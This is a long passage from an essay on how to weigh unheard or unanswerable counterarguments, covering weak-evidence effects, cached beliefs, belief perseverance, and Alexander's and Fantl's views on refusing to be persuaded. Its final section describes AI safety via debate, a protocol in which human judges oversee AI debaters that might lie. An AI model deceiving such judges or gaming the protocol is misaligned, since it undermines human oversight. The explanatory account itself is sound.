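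| Stick shown | Chance if the contestant chose at random | Chance if it is the longest stick |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

A judge who is sure of seeing the longest stick should become more confident in "longer" only if that stick is 9 inches long.

Barnett and colleagues showed 723 participants a set of five sticks and asked which one each contestant would show. The participants then acted as the judge and saw a stick from a different, hidden set. Two-thirds of them had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. When these people saw a stick only one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their belief in the contestant's claim fell to an average of 34.7 on a 100-point scale, where 50 was neutral. Among the other participants, the average was 50.1, so the stick had no effect on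 their belief.

The first group moved in the direction their expectations required, but less far than the table suggests for someone certain of seeing the longest stick. The second group was not necessarily naive, since some may have thought a clever contestant would avoid the most extreme stick to seem impartial.

Because participants brought their own expectations to the game, some other difference between the groups could explain the result. Careless participants, for example, might have answered both parts poorly, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed their attention checks. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a future experiment could train people to expect strong or weak evidence first.

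These participants seemed to do much better than the students who read one side of a legal case, but they had been told exactly what each contestant wanted and how strong a stick could be. They had also just been asked to choose sticks as the contestants would, which may have prompted them to think about the missing evidence, much as the rating question did for the students. Barnett and colleagues do not claim that people always make such inferences unprompted.

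Barnett and colleagues accept that people may also neglect other causes, as Fernbach's group proposed. So whether the weak evidence effect is an error depends on where the evidence came from. It makes sense to believe a claim less when a capable advocate had every reason to give a better argument for it and didn't, but not when someone merely came across a weak argument.

### When a speaker gives too many reasons

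Speakers can also arouse suspicion by giving more reasons than seem necessary. In *The lady doth protest too much!* (2026), Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues argue that giving reasons takes effort, so people tend not to give them when they expect agreement. A listener who hears an elaborate defence of something ordinary may therefore infer that the speaker expected an objection.

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh showed 60 people text-message conversations in which one character told another about something they had done. The action was either minor, such as ordering takeaway, or important, such as moving to a new flat. The character gave either no reasons for it or four good ones. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how favourably the speaker had expected the other person to feel about the action and how favourably that person would feel now.

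For minor actions, the four reasons made participants think the speaker had expected a less favourable reaction, and the odds of a higher rating fell by roughly half. For important actions, this effect disappeared.

The results for the second rating were less conclusive. Giving four reasons made important actions seem better, but made no clear difference to minor ones. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that the reasons did support the minor actions, but that the hint of an objection cancelled their effect. Under their model, reasons could even leave the listener with a lower opinion than silence would have, but this did not happen in the experiment. They think it might appear in a larger study with different numbers of reasons, since four may be too many and none too few.

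In the conversations about important actions, the other person had prompted the speaker to explain, whereas the speaker gave reasons for minor actions unprompted. The difference in results may therefore be due to the prompting, the importance of the action or both. Two participants gave another explanation for the unneeded reasons, saying that the speaker sometimes seemed to be showing off their virtue.

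A defence can be the first sign that a counterargument exists, which is why the finding about expected disagreement matters here. If a teacher recommended Skinner to Pat and then spent ten minutes insisting, unprompted, that behaviourism can explain language, Pat could reasonably guess that somebody had argued otherwise. How much this should change her belief in behaviourism depends, as before, on whether a true theory would have been less likely to attract that objection.

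### Corrections that may help

The simplest correction is to ask how strong the missing side is likely to be before settling on an estimate. This takes a few seconds, and in one experiment it removed more than half of the gap between the predictions of students who had read opposite sides of a legal case. The experiment used only two cases and did not show that the predictions became more accurate. The students also had no stake in the outcome, and people who care about the answer may find it harder to rate the other side fairly.

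When there is more time, it helps to list every reason one can find against the belief, without aiming for a particular number. People tend to ignore how strong their listed objections are, so the next step is to take the strongest one and ask how much it alone should lower their confidence. Koriat and colleagues did not test that step, but it addresses the weakness they found. A short list is reassuring only to someone who knows enough about the subject to have found good objections, so it should not reassure Pat, who has read one book of psychology.

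Someone who hears a weak argument should instead ask who chose it and whether that person wanted it to succeed. Sloman pointed out that people can undermine an opposing position by emphasising its weakest argument. If a critic of behaviourism tells Pat about a feeble argument for it, she has no reason to think that behaviourists lack better ones. She would have a reason to think so if a leading behaviourist offered her the same argument as the best available.

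## Checking whether your belief already allows for the argument

The same objection should lower a person's confidence only once. Someone who weighed it when they formed a belief has already made that adjustment. People often can't tell whether they have done so, because they remember what they concluded but not how they got there.

### Why people keep conclusions and lose reasons

In *Change in View* (1986), Harman treats much of this forgetting as sensible. His principle of clutter avoidance, quoted in *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022), is that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". Harman used it against the view that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France could infer that Paris is in France or Peru, and could keep adding countries. Harman (1984) explained that the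 principle covers only explicit beliefs, since implicit ones take up no room in the mind.

To remember why you hold each belief, and why you accepted each of those reasons, you would have to store far more than the beliefs themselves. Michaelian (2010) argues that normal forgetting is closer to a virtue than a defect, because clearing out clutter improves a person's beliefs overall. Some reasons also cannot be put into words. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives the example of a listener who knows that the reader on a record is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Hearing the voice raises the listener's confidence that it is Gielgud from about 50 to 90 per cent, but the listener could not describe which features of the sound raised it.

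A cached belief is one that a person keeps after forgetting the reasons for it. The term comes from computing, where a cache stores the results of earlier calculations so the machine doesn't have to repeat them. In *Cached Thoughts* (2007), Yudkowsky guesses that most human thinking is looking up stored results. He describes a man whose neighbour once told him that the best way to remove a chimney was to knock out the fireplace, let the bricks drop, knock those out and repeat. Years later the man tried it, with bad results. The neighbour knew little about chimneys, and Yudkowsky suspects that the man would have been more critical if he had thought of the idea himself.

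A person with a cached belief may have weighed the objection, been unaware of it, or copied the belief from someone else. Whether a copied belief already allows for the objection depends on whether the original source weighed it, and the chimney story shows the risk of assuming that it did.

Nobody has time to recheck every belief. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed sharing the work: if a hundred people each recheck ten different beliefs and one result in a hundred changes, they need to tell each other about only ten changes. Hearing of a counterargument is a good reason to include the belief it challenges among those to recheck.

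### Counting an objection twice, or not at all

Holden formed his opinions about government spending fifteen years ago. He remembers that he was 80 per cent confident, but little else. Now he hears that a respected economist has an objection, and he thinks such an objection is a third as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. If the objection is new to him, his odds should fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, and his confidence to 57 per cent.

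But suppose he already considered this objection fifteen years ago and has since forgotten it. It lowered his odds then from 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent, to the 4 to 1 he remembers. If he now drops to 57 per cent, he has counted it twice. If he forgets again and hears it next year, he will fall to 31 per cent because of a single objection.

He could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose he never came across the objection, but he remembers studying the subject carefully and the matter feels settled. He then stays at 80 per cent when he should drop to 57.

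Holden can reduce both risks in three steps:

1. Recall when and how he formed the belief. If the objection is more recent, he cannot have weighed it then, unless he thought of it himself.
2. Ask whether he would have predicted this objection. A belief can allow for an objection that its owner expected but never met. It is best to answer before hearing the details, because most things seem predictable afterwards, as with a friend who "saw it coming" whenever the stock market moves.
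3. Estimate the chance, w, that his confidence already allows for the objection.

His new confidence is then a mixture:

new confidence = w × (confidence if he has already allowed for it) + (1 − w) × (confidence if he has not)

Suppose the objection was in the standard surveys when Holden was reading, so he first puts w at 70 per cent. However, he has no memory of it. If he would remember an objection he had weighed with probability 0.4, and would certainly have no memory of one he had not, then w falls to

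(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.58

His new confidence is 0.58 × 80 + 0.42 × 57, or about 70 per cent. Not remembering the objection is only weak evidence that he never considered it, since people forget so much.

People can also read an objection without weighing it. The volunteers in Koriat's experiments wrote down objections to their answers, but their confidence hardly depended on how strong those objections were. If Holden thinks there is a one in four chance that he read the objection and dismissed it without weighing it, w drops to 0.44 and his confidence to 67 per cent.

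### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People can't reliably estimate w from how settled a belief feels, because a belief can survive the loss of all its evidence. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments on this, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, then explained that these results had been assigned at random before the test began. The participants understood and accepted this, yet the false results still affected how they rated their abilities and how well they expected to do in future.

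In the second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the explanation also kept their first impressions of the participants' ability, so the effect cannot come only from people wanting to think well of themselves or dwelling on a failure. Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller "process" debriefing, in which they explained how impressions can persist after the evidence for them is gone. This generally removed the participants' mistaken views of themselves.

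Later research on debriefing supports this. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) report that standard debriefings generally don't fully correct the effects of several kinds of manipulation, and that process debriefing works better against false feedback. Other researchers have tried explaining how the false feedback works, or holding a longer, more personal conversation. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman cites the suicide-note experiments as evidence that beliefs persist even without social pressure to hold them.

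*Belief Perseverance* reports a more surprising result from two experiments in which researchers reported outcomes and later discredited them. People who had listed many reasons for the reported outcome showed no perseverance, while people who had listed many reasons for an alternative outcome showed more. This looks like another ease-of-recall effect, and larger studies have failed to reproduce some of those, so relying on it as a remedy would be unwise.

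If a famous study helped to convince Holden and he later learned that its data were worthless, his 80 per cent may therefore still include some support from it. If so, he is overconfident even after fully weighing an objection, and he should correct for the study separately.

### Whether to keep a belief after forgetting its grounds

Philosophers disagree about whether people in Holden's position should keep their beliefs. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, compares two theories. On the foundations theory, a person should hold a belief only while they have a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence theory, a person should keep a belief as long as it fits with their other beliefs, regardless of its origin.

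Harman prefers the coherence theory. He argues that people have lost track of the reasons for most of their beliefs, so the foundations theory would absurdly require them to give up most of those beliefs. He thinks they need to abandon a belief only when they positively believe their reasons for it were no good. Holden has merely forgotten his reasons, so he may keep his belief.

Harman's example of a student named Karen is harder. She receives aptitude test scores that indicate a talent for science and music but not for history or philosophy. She accepts this and concludes that she got good marks in history because the course was easy. Days later she learns that the scores were someone else's. By then her new beliefs support one another, and if she no longer connects them with the test, the coherence theory seems to imply that she may keep them.

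Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that belief perseverance is irrational even under the coherence theory. Someone who has just heard that their test results were random has positive grounds to think their reasons for the belief were no good, so by Harman's own rule they should give it up. This argument seems right about the participants in the suicide-note experiments, who could hardly have forgotten within the session where their opinion of themselves came from. It is less clearly right about a belief formed years ago, because the person may no longer know that it depended on the discredited evidence.

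Harman's argument also depends on how hard it is to keep track of reasons. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, describes it as inferring that one method of revising beliefs is rational because the rival method is too hard. Millgram thinks Harman's arguments illustrate the pitfalls of such reasoning. One problem is that there may be other methods. Holden could not have recorded every reason for every belief, but he could have written down the two or three main reasons for an important one, along with the strongest objection he had considered.

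Computers can keep much fuller records. In 1979 Doyle built a program that stored each reason as a rule with three parts: the beliefs it needed, the beliefs that had to be absent, and the conclusion. When a reason no longer held, the program dropped the conclusion unless some other non-circular argument supported it. With such a record, Holden could look up whether he had already considered the economist's objection. Some defenders of coherence propose ranking beliefs by how reluctant one should be to give them up, and recovering the reasons from the ranking. Doyle replies that any ranking detailed enough for that takes at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves.

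There is still a good case for keeping a belief when no such record exists. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that people whose evidence becomes less informative over time should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported. If they dropped those beliefs, they would foreseeably become less accurate and would accept sets of bets that were sure to lose. They could also manipulate themselves into pleasant beliefs by arranging to lose contrary evidence. If Schwarz is right, Holden should start from the 80 per cent he remembers, not from the lower figure he could defend today. Someone with good reason to think they formed the belief carelessly should start lower.

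### Closer scrutiny of hostile evidence

Holden may have met several objections over the years and found a flaw in each. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Kelly asks whether a belief with this history can be justified. The essay begins with experiments in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixture of studies. Their views typically moved further apart. They read the studies that opposed their view more closely than the ones that supported it, and many of the flaws they found were real.

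Kelly defends part of this behaviour with a story about Cebes, who is sure that humans have no immortal soul. Socrates gives him an argument that they do. If Cebes rejects the argument only because he disbelieves its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief leads him to study the argument so carefully that he finds a subtle ambiguity he would otherwise have missed, he has as good a reason to reject it as a believer in immortal souls would have after finding the same flaw.

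Close scrutiny can also reveal rival explanations. In one of Kelly's examples, a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than a neighbouring state without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two readers start out undecided about deterrence. One thinks the lower rate had an 80 per cent chance if the death penalty deters and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't, so the news raises this reader's confidence in deterrence to 67 per cent. The other also notices that the state has an older population, and so puts the second figure at 70 per cent instead of 40. This reader's confidence rises only to 53 per cent. Both respond reasonably to what they have thought of, although a reader who already disbelieved in deterrence would have been more likely to look for the second explanation.

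A natural objection is that the order in which people receive evidence should not affect what they may reasonably believe. Two readers could see the same two conflicting studies in opposite orders. Each accepts the first study they read, examines the second more suspiciously, and ends up siding with the first.

Kelly accepts the principle about order but denies that the readers break it. They have the same data, which is evidence in the narrow sense. But evidence in the broad sense also includes anything else a person is aware of that affects what they are justified in believing, such as the rival explanations they have thought of. The readers' broad evidence differs because reading in a different order led them to think of different things. If one of them had reached the same broad evidence by another route, the same belief would be justified.

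This defence does not cover people who discount a study simply because it conflicts with their view. Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran the original death penalty experiment, thought people could reasonably trust studies more when the results agreed with a well-founded belief. Kelly objects that the order in which people got the evidence really would then decide what they should believe, since two people could have the same evidence in every sense and still be required to disagree.

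Kelly also makes a concession that matters for Holden. People who know about this tendency know that their evidence is likely to favour whatever they believed first, so they should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it, especially if they have held them since childhood and now think their original reasons were poor. Kelly doesn't say how much less confident they should be. One way to find out is to take the best argument for the belief and spend as long looking for its flaws as they spent on the last objection.

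### Old evidence and new arguments

When a person already knows every fact in a new objection, it may seem that their belief must already allow for it. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a similar puzzle about scientific theories in 1980, now called the problem of old evidence. If a scientist is already certain of a fact E, then P(E) and P(E|T) are both 1 for any theory T that the scientist does not rule out, so Bayes' rule leaves P(T) unchanged. The standard example is Mercury's orbit, which was already known when Einstein's theory explained it.

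Garber's answer was that Einstein learned a logical link. He treated "T entails E" as a claim with its own probability, so discovering the link supports the theory if

P(T|T entails E) > P(T)

Garber showed that this can hold for a consistent reasoner, but whether it does depends on what else the reasoner believes.

The same approach works for objections, even when the evidence doesn't entail that the belief is false. Young children often say "goed" instead of "went", though they rarely hear adults say it. Suppose Pat has always known this but never connected it with Skinner's behaviourism. A friend now argues that behaviourism has trouble explaining it, because nobody rewarded the children for copying "goed". Pat thinks there was a 20 per cent chance that someone could make such an argument if behaviourism is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. Her confidence in behaviourism should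 fall from 80 to 57 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about children.

She could instead decide that she miscalculated her earlier confidence by assuming that children were equally likely to say "goed" whether or not behaviourism was true, when the likelihood ratio should have been one third. Correcting the ratio would also bring her to 57 per cent. If she makes both adjustments, she counts the same discovery twice and falls to 31 per cent.

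A known fact can also turn out to support a theory. If Pat lowered her confidence in behaviourism whenever somebody pointed out a known fact that seemed to count against it, and never heard about the facts it explains well, a critic could talk her out of it just by choosing which facts to mention. She should ask how many known facts her friend considered before finding one that seemed to be a problem for the theory.

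## Deciding what to do with an argument you cannot fault

If Pat decides that her belief doesn't already account for Chomsky's critique, the obvious next step is to read it. How much this would help depends on how well she can tell good arguments about psychology from bad ones. If bad arguments would convince her almost as often as good ones, she would learn very little from being convinced, and could end up further from the truth than if she hadn't read the critique.

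### Velikovsky and the rebuttals

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes being in this position in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky drastically rewrote ancient history. The book seemed so obviously right that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed devastating, and he couldn't believe he had been taken in. Then he read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

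Alexander escaped by reading other authors of the same kind. One explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, and others as a memory of a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. These theories could not all be true, yet each seemed practically proven. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

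Alexander calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness. If someone offers him a good argument that the early Bronze Age was nothing like what historians think, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind. He applies the policy mainly to "infamously deceptive arguments" in fields he knows little about. But he thinks people who are easily out-argued should use it much more widely, because otherwise any smooth-talking salesman or politician could persuade them of anything.

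### How much being convinced is worth

Alexander defends the policy with Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. Most readers can probably tell the two apart a little better than chance, so for them it is weak evidence.

Suppose two readers are each 90 per cent confident in a belief, and each reads an argument against it. Sound arguments convince the first reader 85 per cent of the time, and unsound ones 80 per cent of the time. For the second reader, the rates are 60 and 10 per cent. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that the argument is sound if the belief is false and unsound if it is true. A reader who finds the argument convincing should then have these odds:

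first reader: 9 × 0.80/0.85 = 8.5 to 1

second reader: 9 × 0.10/0.60 = 1.5 to 1

| Reader | Sound arguments that convince them | Unsound arguments that convince them | New confidence if convinced | New confidence if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 80% | 89% | 92% |
| Second | 60% | 10% | 60% | 95% |

The first reader accepts more sound arguments than the second but nearly as many unsound ones, so their verdict is weak evidence either way. The second reader's figures slightly overstate the drop in confidence, because people also make bad arguments against false beliefs. If only half of the arguments against false beliefs were sound, the second reader's confidence should fall to 72 per cent instead of 60.

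These figures help readers decide whether to read the argument at all. Suppose both readers will act on the belief only while they are at least 80 per cent sure of it. Reading the argument could change what the second reader does but not what the first does, so the first may as well skip it.

Reading arguments does harm when people overestimate their own judgement. Suppose the first reader thinks they are as discerning as the second, and reads three unsound arguments against a true belief. If their verdicts are independent, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three arguments will convince them. If that happens, their confidence in the belief will fall from 90 per cent to 4 per cent, when it should fall only to 88 per cent.

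Alexander's policy goes further than his reasoning supports. He says he will not admit even the slightest possibility that the person arguing with him is right. But someone who is 90 per cent confident and learns nothing from an argument should stay at 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of being wrong.

### Estimating your own rates

Alexander's discovery about the Flood gives you a good way to estimate how often unsound arguments convince you. If arguments for four incompatible theories all convinced you, at least three of those arguments were unsound. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three out of three becomes four out of five, or 80 per cent. This estimate is too high if you remember only the most persuasive cranks and have forgotten those who didn't convince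 you.

The other rate takes more work to estimate. You could ask someone who knows the field to collect twenty arguments that specialists accept and twenty that they have refuted, and give them to you without saying which are which. If 12 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones convince you, you can clearly tell them apart. If the numbers are 17 and 16, you may not be able to tell them apart at all, because each rate could easily be off by 9 percentage points.

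The results apply only to arguments like the ones tested. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but has found that medical theories linking every illness to some obscure chemical can be as persuasive as Velikovsky's. The test may also make people look more reliable than they are, since they are likely to be fairer to an argument about somebody else's belief than to one about their own.

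### The dogmatism puzzle

Alexander refuses to change his mind because he can't judge the arguments. Other people might refuse because they already know the answer. They face a puzzle that Harman took from Kripke: if people may dismiss as misleading any evidence against what they know, they never need to reconsider it. A sceptic could use the same premise to argue that nobody knows anything, since nobody may dismiss all future evidence. Harman (1973) rejects both conclusions, because acquiring the evidence can destroy the knowledge. Once the library detective hears Tom's mother testify, he no longer knows that Tom took the book.

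This explains why the detective shouldn't ignore the testimony after hearing it. Following Kripke and John Hawthorne, *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2024) points out that it doesn't explain why he shouldn't leave the room before she speaks. While he still has his knowledge, it seems he could protect it by avoiding everyone who disagrees, or by taking a pill that stops him from changing his mind. Someone deciding whether to open a book is in the same position.

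One answer is that almost everything we know has some small chance of being false, so it can be worth looking at the evidence. Salow, an Oxford philosopher, thinks the puzzle can be solved without such probabilities. His solution involves a principle called Preservation: if a discovery is consistent with everything you may reasonably believe, you may keep all your beliefs after making it. Philosophers disagree about whether Preservation is true, but Salow argues that the puzzle fails either way.

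Suppose you have read in the Times that Arsenal beat Chelsea, and you would have to give up that belief if the Guardian reported a defeat. You expect the Guardian to report a win, because you believe Arsenal won and you think the Guardian is a decent newspaper, so you have no reason to avoid reading it. You may think a worse newspaper could have got the result wrong, but you would go on believing the Times if that paper disagreed.

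Suppose that Preservation is false, as another of Salow's examples suggests. You pick up a suitcase that feels like 15 kg, and reasonably conclude that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. You accept that it might weigh more than 17.5 kg. But if you learned that it did, you would discover that your estimate was far off, and you could no longer be sure the suitcase weighed less than 18 kg.

Suppose you believe that a suitcase weighs less than 18 kg, and someone offers to tell you whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg. You might think you should refuse, because a "no" would leave your belief in place and a "yes" would make you lose a belief you now take to be true. Salow replies that you should evaluate the loss on the supposition that it happens, which requires the suitcase to weigh more than 17.5 kg. On that supposition, you are no longer sure that it weighs less than 18 kg, so you have no reason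 to think you would be losing a true belief.

Salow concludes that people should stay open to evidence because, if what they find counts strongly against their view, there is a good chance that the view is wrong. This fits the second reader in the table, whose chance of being wrong is 10 per cent at the start but 40 per cent if the argument convinces them. For the first reader, it rises only from 10 to 11 per cent. Salow also assumes that people expect to respond rationally to whatever they find, and says that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic when they don't expect to. A reader who knows that they are easily misled therefore has a better excuse for not reading a book than one who is merely sure of being right.

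### Fantl's case for keeping your belief

Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that someone who reads an argument carefully, finds every step compelling and cannot say what is wrong with it may still know that its conclusion is false. He calls such arguments apparently flawless. Almost everyone accepts this about trick arguments. Someone who can't find the division by zero in a "proof" that 1 equals 0 still knows that 1 does not equal 0. Fantl thinks the same can be true when the question is controversial. John Stuart Mill took a stricter view of opinions in general, holding that a person who cannot refute the reasons on the other side should suspend judgement.

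His argument starts from the fact that clever people work hard to produce convincing arguments about controversial questions, often using methods that outsiders can't judge. If an outsider knows the answer to such a question, there could easily be an argument against it that they couldn't fault. Their evidence was good enough for knowledge despite that possibility, so it will often still be good enough after they come across such an argument, because finding one shouldn't surprise them much.

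Fantl also makes this point with Bayes' rule, and the first reader in the table illustrates it. If 90 per cent was comfortably enough for knowledge, 89 per cent probably is too.

A reader who finds no flaw in an argument has the argument itself to consider as well as that fact, and the argument may contain excellent evidence. Fantl's answer draws on Christensen's view of a person who has taken a drug that impairs reasoning. People who have good reason to think they can't judge a certain kind of argument, and who really can't, should set aside its content and consider only the fact that they found no flaw.

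That raises the question of why they shouldn't set aside their own reasons too. Fantl replies that they may be able to judge one kind of evidence but not the other. An ordinary person can tell that climate scientists agree about the causes of global warming, but can't evaluate a dissenter's technical case against them. Being an amateur can help here, because an amateur would expect to miss any flaw in the dissenter's case. An expert who found no flaw would have a serious reason for doubt, since an expert would probably have noticed one.

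Fantl acknowledges that the defence does not help people whose own reasons are of the same kind as the counterargument. For example, someone who disbelieves in 37-legged mammals only because nobody has ever seen one can't dismiss the sight of one by saying that they are unable to judge what they see.

A counterargument's existence can be evidence even if you lack the expertise to assess it. In an example that Fantl adapts from Todd Dilling, a surgeon tells you that you have a broken bone in your wrist. Your employer sends you to the company doctor, where you see a note on your X-ray that says "No visible fracture". You can't see a fracture either, but that hardly matters because you don't know how to read X-rays. You should still be less sure that the bone is broken, because you would not expect to find such a note if it were. If you had been certain that the company doctor would argue against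 a fracture whatever the X-ray showed, you could stay about as sure as before.

### The 2024 symposium

Ballantyne, who argued that unread books can be a reason for doubt, discussed Fantl's position in a 2024 symposium. He agreed that a reader can dismiss an article in which industry-funded scientists deny that smoking causes cancer, even if the reader can't find its flaws. But he thought the reader can do so because they know what independent experts believe and who paid for the article, and that being an amateur does nothing to justify the dismissal.

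Ballantyne made two objections to relying on amateurism. The first was to Fantl's claim that people can sometimes know something just because it seems obvious to them. Ballantyne replied that amateurs have not seen a representative sample of the evidence on a specialised subject, so their sense of what is obvious about it is unreliable, and right only by luck when it is right.

Ballantyne's second objection was that thoughtful amateurs should be uneasy about their advantage. They know that an expert who found the argument flawless would have to become less confident, yet they can keep their own confidence only because they never became experts. He suggested that they should therefore become at least a little less confident too.

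Fantl answered that an amateur could equally reason that the argument would naturally look worrying to someone who doesn't understand it, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. He accepted that amateurs may lose their knowledge if they learn that an expert has looked for a mistake and found none. He replied to the first objection that nobody needs to be a moral philosopher to know that some acts are horribly wrong, and that amateurs also have other sources of knowledge.

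Fantl has the stronger argument in the second exchange. Suppose the first reader has found an argument convincing, is now 89 per cent confident, and considers showing it to an expert who has the second reader's rates and whose verdict is independent of theirs. The argument has a 15 per cent chance of convincing the expert, which would lower the reader's confidence to 59 per cent, and an 85 per cent chance of not doing so, which would raise it to 95. The average, weighted by these chances, is still 89, so imagining the expert is no reason for the reader to change their confidence, but they have a good reason to ask a real expert because either verdict would change it.

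Ballantyne's first objection is more damaging. Amateurism can explain why a counterargument should barely lower a person's confidence, but not why the confidence was high to begin with. Ballantyne and Fantl largely agree about what the person should do if that confidence came from experts. But someone whose confidence came from a feeling that the answer is obvious needs some reason to trust that feeling on that subject.

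Ballantyne also doubted that the theory could guide anyone, since people often can't tell whether they know something or only think they do. Fantl admitted it is not a complete guide. He compared it to the rule that pulling the trigger is safe if the gun is empty. That rule is true and important, but dangerous to anyone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty.

### What a policy of refusal protects

The main trouble with refusing to change one's mind is that it protects whatever a person already believes, whether or not it is true. Alexander notes that people reject arguments for beliefs that sound weird to them, and that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. A believer in astrology who can't judge arguments about it has the same grounds for ignoring an astronomer as Alexander has for ignoring Velikovsky.

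Whether refusal does more good than harm depends on the readers. Suppose a thousand people each hold a different belief with 90 per cent confidence, and 900 of the beliefs are true. Each person reads one argument against their belief and abandons it if convinced. If they all have the first reader's rates, they will abandon 85 false beliefs and 720 true ones, so they would do far better to refuse. If they have the second reader's rates, they will abandon 60 false beliefs and 90 true ones. Even they should not simply switch sides when an argument convinces them, but if they kept their confidence unchanged, they would miss the chance to become less confident in 60 of their 100 false beliefs.

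Deferring to respected people can fail too. In a comment on Alexander's essay, a law student who had researched the history of eugenics said that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons. The commenter thought Butler might have been lucky. Someone who ignored clever arguments would have done better here than someone who trusted the leading judges of the day.

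Alexander grants that a society needs some people who take strange arguments seriously. He thinks they are more likely to become followers of Velikovsky, or even terrorists, but that only they can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong and get others to consider it. His own policy depends on such people. He can trust archaeologists about Velikovsky because some of them were willing to examine the evidence. If they had all refused, as he does, he would have no reason to trust their agreement.

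A person can also refuse to be persuaded and still listen. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, McCormick (2024) agrees with Fantl that people rarely have a duty to be open-minded about claims they know are false. But she thinks it can be worth hearing out a friend who has begun to believe in the QAnon conspiracy theory, to understand what attracted them to it and perhaps help them give it up.

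### When to read, defer or suspend judgement

Reading an argument yourself makes sense if you have some evidence that you can judge arguments of that kind and the result could change something you do or care about. It helps to decide beforehand how much you will lower your confidence if the argument convinces you. Someone with the second reader's rates who plans to drop from 90 per cent to 60 is less likely to overreact and drop to 10.

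If you can't judge the argument, it is usually better to defer to people who can. It helps to find out what they think of this particular argument, because a consensus that formed before it appeared doesn't reflect their assessment of it. For medical claims, this often means waiting until researchers have repeated a study and others have reviewed the results, as Alexander says responsible doctors do. Deferring also takes some skill. Fantl cites a 2016 report by the Stanford History Education Group, which found that even college students often failed to ask who was behind a one-sided website.

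Suspending judgement is appropriate when you can't judge the argument and the people who can are divided, as they are about free will. Sammy can still think compatibilism is more likely than not, but she should stop treating it as settled. She should not suspend judgement about everything she can't defend in an argument, or she would have to stop believing that things move until she had refuted Zeno.

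Sometimes people have to act before they know. A driver who is 60 per cent sure that a bridge is safe should still find another route. For the same reason, someone who hears a brilliant argument for doing something drastic and irreversible should need much more than their own failure to find a flaw before acting on it.

Pat was 57 per cent confident in behaviourism after she heard that Chomsky had convinced competent psychologists. If she has the first reader's rates, reading the review and finding it convincing should lower her confidence only to 56 per cent, and finding it unconvincing should raise it only to 64. She would learn more by asking several psychologists what they think of the review and how behaviourists answer it. If she wants to judge it herself, she should start with a book that presents both sides in full. Fantl points out that an author who does this also teaches readers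 enough to evaluate the argument, so they can less easily dismiss it as beyond them.

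## Judging an AI debate when an objection goes unanswered

Pat can ask several psychologists what they think of Chomsky's review, but people supervising an AI system that knows more than any available expert may have nobody to ask except another AI system. Debate uses one such system to check another. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

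### How debate works

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The two systems are allowed to give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hope that after many debates both will learn to answer honestly, so that people can ask them questions without running a debate. This depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

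"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side gives up because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the express service.

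The judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. Each system follows a single line of argument, and a system that changes its answer halfway through loses. The judge assumes that each side made its best points. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can guess which is stronger without being able to evaluate their moves.

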